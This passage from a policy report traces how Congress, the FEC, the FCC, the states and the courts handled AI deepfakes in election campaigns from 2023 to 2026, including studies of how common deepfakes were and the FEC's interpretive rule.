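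The Republican idea of confidence in elections hardly addresses AI. Photo ID and clean voter rolls can stop an ineligible person from voting, but they don't help an eligible voter whom a fake official has sent to the wrong place. Deepfakes fit much better with the Democrats' concern about false information, yet Toulouse Oliver and Benson discussed false information at length without mentioning deepfakes. They may have had more pressing problems, since the people outside Benson's house believed, without a deepfake, that she had committed treason.

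### How common were deceptive deepfakes in 2024?

The best-known review of election deepfakes suggests that the secretaries were right not to make AI their main worry. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide, asking whether each creator meant to deceive anyone and what similar content would have cost without AI.

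They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that voice actors or video editors could have produced content similar to the deceptive cases for no more than a few hundred dollars. They cited the News Literacy Project's finding that "cheap fakes," such as misleadingly edited videos made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of election misinformation.

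The New Hampshire robocall fits this argument fairly well. The AI voice cost $150, and a good human impressionist might not have charged much more.

The review has limits. WIRED's database contained publicly known cases, so it could easily have missed a call to one county clerk or a video in a private group chat. Counting fakes also doesn't show how many people believed them. The cost of a single fake matters less to someone who wants hundreds of versions in several languages, which AI can produce much more cheaply than actors can.

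Kapoor and Narayanan's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI transformed political deception in 2024, but weaker evidence about the attack Fontes rehearsed. That attack needs only one convincing fake, sent to the right people shortly before a vote. Arizona's exercises could be worthwhile even if such attacks are rare, because checking a suspicious instruction takes only a phone call.

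## Why did members disagree over who should make the rules?

Committee members rarely argued with each other about rules for AI in elections. Joseph Morelle wanted the FEC and the FCC to act under their existing powers. Most objections came from Republican commissioners at the two agencies and from Republican senators, who said the agencies lacked authority or would burden political speech. Bryan Steil and Laurel Lee do not appear to have taken a public position on either agency's plans. By December 2026 neither agency appeared to have issued a binding rule on AI in political ads, and the states had written most of the existing rules.

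### The FEC hearing of September 20, 2023

All six FEC commissioners appeared before the Committee on September 20, 2023, at its first oversight hearing of the agency in 12 years. The advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC to state that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes and other deceptive AI content in campaign ads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), the commissioners deadlocked in June over whether even to invite public comment, and some doubted that they had any authority over AI ads. In August they agreed to take comments on a second petition, and the comment period was still open during the hearing.

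The commissioners hardly mentioned the petition in their testimony. The FEC's *Testimony Before the Committee on House Administration* (2023) is a long account of budgets, staffing and enforcement, and its only sentence on the petition gives the deadline for comments. Two Republican commissioners also submitted their own statements, *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey* (Cooksey, 2023) and *Written Testimony of Allen J. Dickerson* (Dickerson, 2023), which cover free speech and the agency's backlog of cases but not AI.

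Greg Murphy, the North Carolina Republican, brought up deepfakes. "Good Lord, who knows what this is going to look like in 20 years?" he said, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). He told the commissioners it was up to them to be objective and keep things free and fair. He was speaking in passing, but he seemed to assume that the FEC would be responsible for dealing with deepfakes. Apart from Steil's sentence four months later about the Biden robocall, this is probably the most direct comment on election deepfakes from any of the Committee's Republicans.

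Members were more interested in whether the FEC worked at all. Morelle said its staff had recommended investigating 59 cases of alleged illegal coordination between campaigns and outside groups since 2010, and the commissioners had approved seven. Staff had also found reason to believe violations occurred in 26 matters involving Donald Trump's organization, and Republican commissioners had voted down all 26. Democrats wanted to cut the commission to five members, which would prevent ties.

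Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's vice chairman, defended the even split as protection against partisan investigations. He said commissioners had reached some bipartisan agreement in 90% of the 500 cases they had completed since January 2021. Morelle replied that those were the easy cases.

This argument affects AI because any new FEC rule needs four votes. Democrats wanted a deepfake rule from an agency they thought could not decide hard questions. Republicans saw the four-vote requirement as a safeguard, and they wanted one most for political speech.

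### What the FEC's ban covers

The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation has two parts, which the FEC set out in a notice, the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024):

- A candidate, or someone working for a candidate, may not pretend to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. The FEC reads "damaging" as meaning that the message is intended to suppress votes for the victim.
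- Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

A campaign that mails a letter with its opponent's forged signature would break the first part. A deepfake video is a less certain violation, because a lawyer could argue that the campaign was depicting its opponent, not speaking on the opponent's behalf. Democrats in Congress thought the existing law was sufficient. The Office of Sen. Luján's *Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision* describes a letter in which they pointed out that the FEC had already enforced the ban in other cases.

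Even read generously, the ban would not cover most of the fakes that came up before the Committee in 2024. The Biden robocall impersonated a candidate but did not ask for money. Steve Kramer said the rival campaign he worked for had not known about the call. If so, he was probably not acting as its agent. A Michigan candidate used the voice of Martin Luther King Jr., who was neither a candidate nor a party. A fake Adrian Fontes giving out the wrong polling hours would impersonate an election official. The first part of the ban also does not cover independent groups or anonymous pranksters.

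### Morelle's case for federal rules

The FCC had a broader plan for broadcast ads. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced it in May 2024, and in July the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to propose it, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* (2024). Broadcasters would have to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content, announce on air if it did, and keep a record. The rule would apply to ads about issues as well as candidates. It would not apply to online or streaming ads, where the FCC has less authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Urge FCC to Pass AI Political Ads Proposal*.

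Morelle held a roundtable on AI and elections on September 11, 2024, the afternoon after the six secretaries of state testified. According to Radio & Television Business Report's *A Congressional Chat On AI To Include FEC, FCC Leaders*, the announced speakers were Rosenworcel, FEC Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub and Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University. None of the Republican commissioners who opposed the FCC's plan was on the list.

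Morelle told the roundtable that rules from both agencies were "well within their jurisdictions" and necessary for election security, according to CyberScoop's *House Dem urges FCC to press ahead with disclosure rule around AI*. Rosenworcel accepted that her rule would not apply to the internet, but hoped it would be "norm-changing." Voters who got used to disclosures on television might pause when an online ad had none. But they might instead assume that an ad without a label was genuine.

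Five days later Morelle filed a formal comment supporting the FCC's proposal. In it, he called the lack of guardrails "a clear and present danger" to the information voters would get before the election (Committee on House Administration Democrats, 2024). He argued that television was the right place to start because it was expected to receive more than 70% of the year's political ad spending, forecast at over $12 billion. He wanted other agencies to follow with their own rules.

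Morelle's evidence did not fit the proposal very well. His one example of a deceptive AI ad was the King audio, which CyberScoop reported had appeared on TikTok. The FCC's rule would have covered neither that ad nor the Biden robocall he had cited when announcing the roundtable. He gave no example from television or radio. There could still be a case for acting before the first serious incident, but it is weaker than his claim that the danger was "not a speculative fear."

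The label would also have been too general to distinguish an AI-generated jingle from a deepfake of an opponent, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that supported disclosure. If campaigns used AI for routine editing, most ads might carry the label, and voters would learn to ignore it.

### The case against the agencies

Cooksey, by then the FEC's chairman, argued in a June 3, 2024 letter to Rosenworcel that Congress had made the FEC the only agency in charge of federal campaign finance law, including the disclaimers that political ads must carry (Cooksey, 2024). He cited a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on political fundraising mail. He also said the 2002 campaign finance law, which Rosenworcel had relied on, only required the FCC to compile certain information for the FEC.

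Weintraub, a Democrat, disagreed three days later, writing that the 2002 law had specifically authorized the FCC to regulate certain disclaimers on certain political ads (Weintraub, 2024). She thought no single agency could handle every aspect of AI in elections, and that rules from the FEC and FCC could complement each other. Morelle quoted her letter when he answered Cooksey in his comment.

Weintraub's example suggests that Cooksey overstated his case. But the FCC's power over some disclaimers does not necessarily let it require new ones about AI, and calling the two agencies' roles complementary does not settle what the statutes allow. If the FCC had adopted the rule, a court would probably have had to decide the question.

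Free speech was the other main objection. Cooksey described mandatory disclaimers as "a form of compelled speech," whether the advertiser or the broadcaster had to make them. In 2023, Dickerson had told the Committee that the Supreme Court had instructed that in campaign finance cases "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor." Morelle replied by quoting *Citizens United* and *McConnell*, in which the Court upheld disclosure requirements because they help voters make informed choices.

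Morelle's precedents help his case, but they concern disclosure of who is speaking or paying, while an AI label discloses how an ad was made. A court might consider that information less important, or more important when the ad shows a candidate saying something they never said. A broader labeling requirement would be harder to defend.

Other opponents worried about timing and motive. Cooksey said a rule taking effect weeks before the election would confuse campaigns and make broadcasters reluctant to carry political ads. Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner, called the timing "a recipe for chaos" and implied that the plan was part of an effort to help Democrats win, which Rosenworcel denied. Four Republican senators, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, told her to abandon it (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune, McConnell, Schmitt, Cruz Pan FCC Proposal to Regulate Political Speech*,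 2024). Radio Ink reported that two more, Cynthia Lummis and Mike Lee, backed a bill to block it. None of these people sat on the House Committee, so their views are not evidence of what Steil or Laurel Lee thought.

The Committee's Republicans had a third argument available, state control of elections, but Steil and Lee do not seem to have applied it to AI in public. The ACE Act, which the Republicans sent to the House floor in July 2023, treats states as having primary authority over elections and offers them optional tools. On that view, it would be natural to leave deepfakes to the states.

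At the FEC hearing they promoted the ACE Act for other reasons. Lee asked about a provision that would require a unanimous vote before the FEC could decline to defend itself in court. Steil was concerned that a foreigner could donate to an American nonprofit, which could then pass money to a super PAC to spend on ads. He wanted the act to close this loophole. The majority's account, the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Hearing with the Federal Election Commission* (2023), does not mention AI.

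### Was this a dispute between federal and state power?

Support for state authority only partly explains the disagreement, because Republicans on the Committee supported federal rules when they thought the problem was serious enough. Steil's proposal on foreign money was a federal restriction on campaign spending. The SAVE Act would intrude much further on state authority by making states require proof of citizenship from people registering to vote.

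Supporters of the SAVE Act can reply that the bill would enforce an existing rule, because federal law already bars noncitizens from voting in federal elections. Public Citizen made a similar argument when it said it was only asking the FEC to apply an existing rule, but it did not persuade the Republican commissioners.

States did not divide neatly by party either. Four of the six secretaries who testified in September 2024 came from states that had already passed a law on election deepfakes:

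| State | Secretary of state | Election deepfake law passed by September 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Adrian Fontes (D) | Yes, 2024 |
| Florida | Cord Byrd (R) | Yes, 2024 |
| Michigan | Jocelyn Benson (D) | Yes, 2023 |
| New Mexico | Maggie Toulouse Oliver (D) | Yes, 2024 |
| Ohio | Frank LaRose (R) | No |
| West Virginia | Mac Warner (R) | No |

Republicans controlled Florida's government, and Democrats controlled Michigan's and New Mexico's. In Arizona, a Republican legislature passed the bills and a Democratic governor signed them. Texas and California passed laws as early as 2019. More than a third of states had laws on AI in campaigns by July 2024, and more than half did by the end of 2025.

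The parties disagreed about which threats justified federal action and whom they trusted to police political speech. Republicans worried most about ineligible voters and foreign money, while Democrats worried about deceptive messages and were more willing to let a regulator decide what voters should be told.

### What happened to the federal proposals

The FEC acted on Public Citizen's petition on September 19, 2024, eight days after Morelle's roundtable. It had received more than 2,000 comments, including one from 52 members of Congress who wanted a rule. Two Democratic and two Republican commissioners proposed a compromise, which passed 5–1, according to Torchinsky and Roberts (2024) in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The FEC declined to write a new regulation. Instead, it said in an interpretive rule, a kind of guidance, that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is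 "technology neutral" and applies to AI just as it does to forged signatures.

The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) explained that an interpretive rule does not bind campaigns. This one did not require any labels either, but it does make it harder for a campaign to argue that AI falls outside the ban. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, the two Democrats who had helped write the rule called it "a small piece of the puzzle." Public Citizen had attacked the draft in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*.

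In June, Cooksey gave the FEC's pending work on AI as one reason for the FCC to hold back, but by September he supported ending that work without a new regulation. Although this was consistent with his view that agencies must stay within their legal authority, it left campaigns with no federal disclosure rule from either agency. Axios (2024) had warned in June that the fight could end this way.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted its proposal, and adoption became unlikely when Carr took over as chairman in January 2025. The FEC soon became unable to act. President Trump told Weintraub that she had been removed, and Dickerson resigned at the end of April 2025, leaving three commissioners, one fewer than the FEC needed. In a statement that day from the Committee on House Administration Democrats, Morelle described the FEC as being on life support.

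Congress could have settled the argument about authority by passing a law. On May 15, 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills sponsored by its chairwoman, Amy Klobuchar, but none became law. One, approved 9–2, would have banned materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Another, also approved 9–2, would have required disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. The third, approved 11–0, would have required the EAC to write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

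The House Committee did much less. The Congressional Research Service listed eight House bills on deepfakes from the same Congress, and the Committee sent none of them to the floor. One was a disclaimer bill from Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, referred to the Committee in 2023. Its inaction on voluntary guidelines for election offices is the hardest to explain by concerns about free speech or state control. The guidelines would not restrict anyone's speech, every senator voting in the Rules Committee had supported them, and Steil's Committee oversees the EAC.

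A new law might not have ended the deadlock. The Congressional Research Service warned that if Congress told the FEC to write rules without saying what should be in them, the commissioners might not reach the four votes needed to adopt any.

### State laws and preemption

State laws filled part of the gap, but courts have struck down some of them. In 2024, California passed one law that banned certain deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. A federal judge suspended most of the ban that October and struck down both laws in August 2025. The judge ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

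Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, along with a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend that law, but on procedural grounds, so the decision does little to show that other states' bans would survive a challenge. Laws that only require a disclaimer are probably safer in court than bans, although a badly designed disclaimer can also burden parody.

The Section 230 ruling was a case of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Republicans in Washington have since tried to go much further. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, and the wording was broad enough to threaten some deepfake laws. Steil and the Committee's other Republicans voted for the bill, but it also contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought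 about state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. It also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Carr, who had opposed AI disclosures in political ads partly because he thought the FCC lacked authority, would lead that work.

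### The October 2026 appeal to technology companies

With no federal rule in place, two House members from outside the Committee questioned AI companies directly. In May 2026 Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, gave seven companies 30 days to explain how they would keep misleading election information from voters, MeriTalk reported.

Morelle joined a similar appeal in October, with Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, all Democrats. They urged technology executives to "enhance--not reduce" their election security efforts in the last days before the midterms, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. They wanted social media platforms and AI firms to do more to stop deceptive AI content, false information about voting and foreign influence operations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election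 security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. That is a serious weakness if voters use chatbots to check whether a suspicious video is real.

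The companies were free to ignore the October letter. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will be harder to ignore after January 3, 2027, when they take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena the companies.
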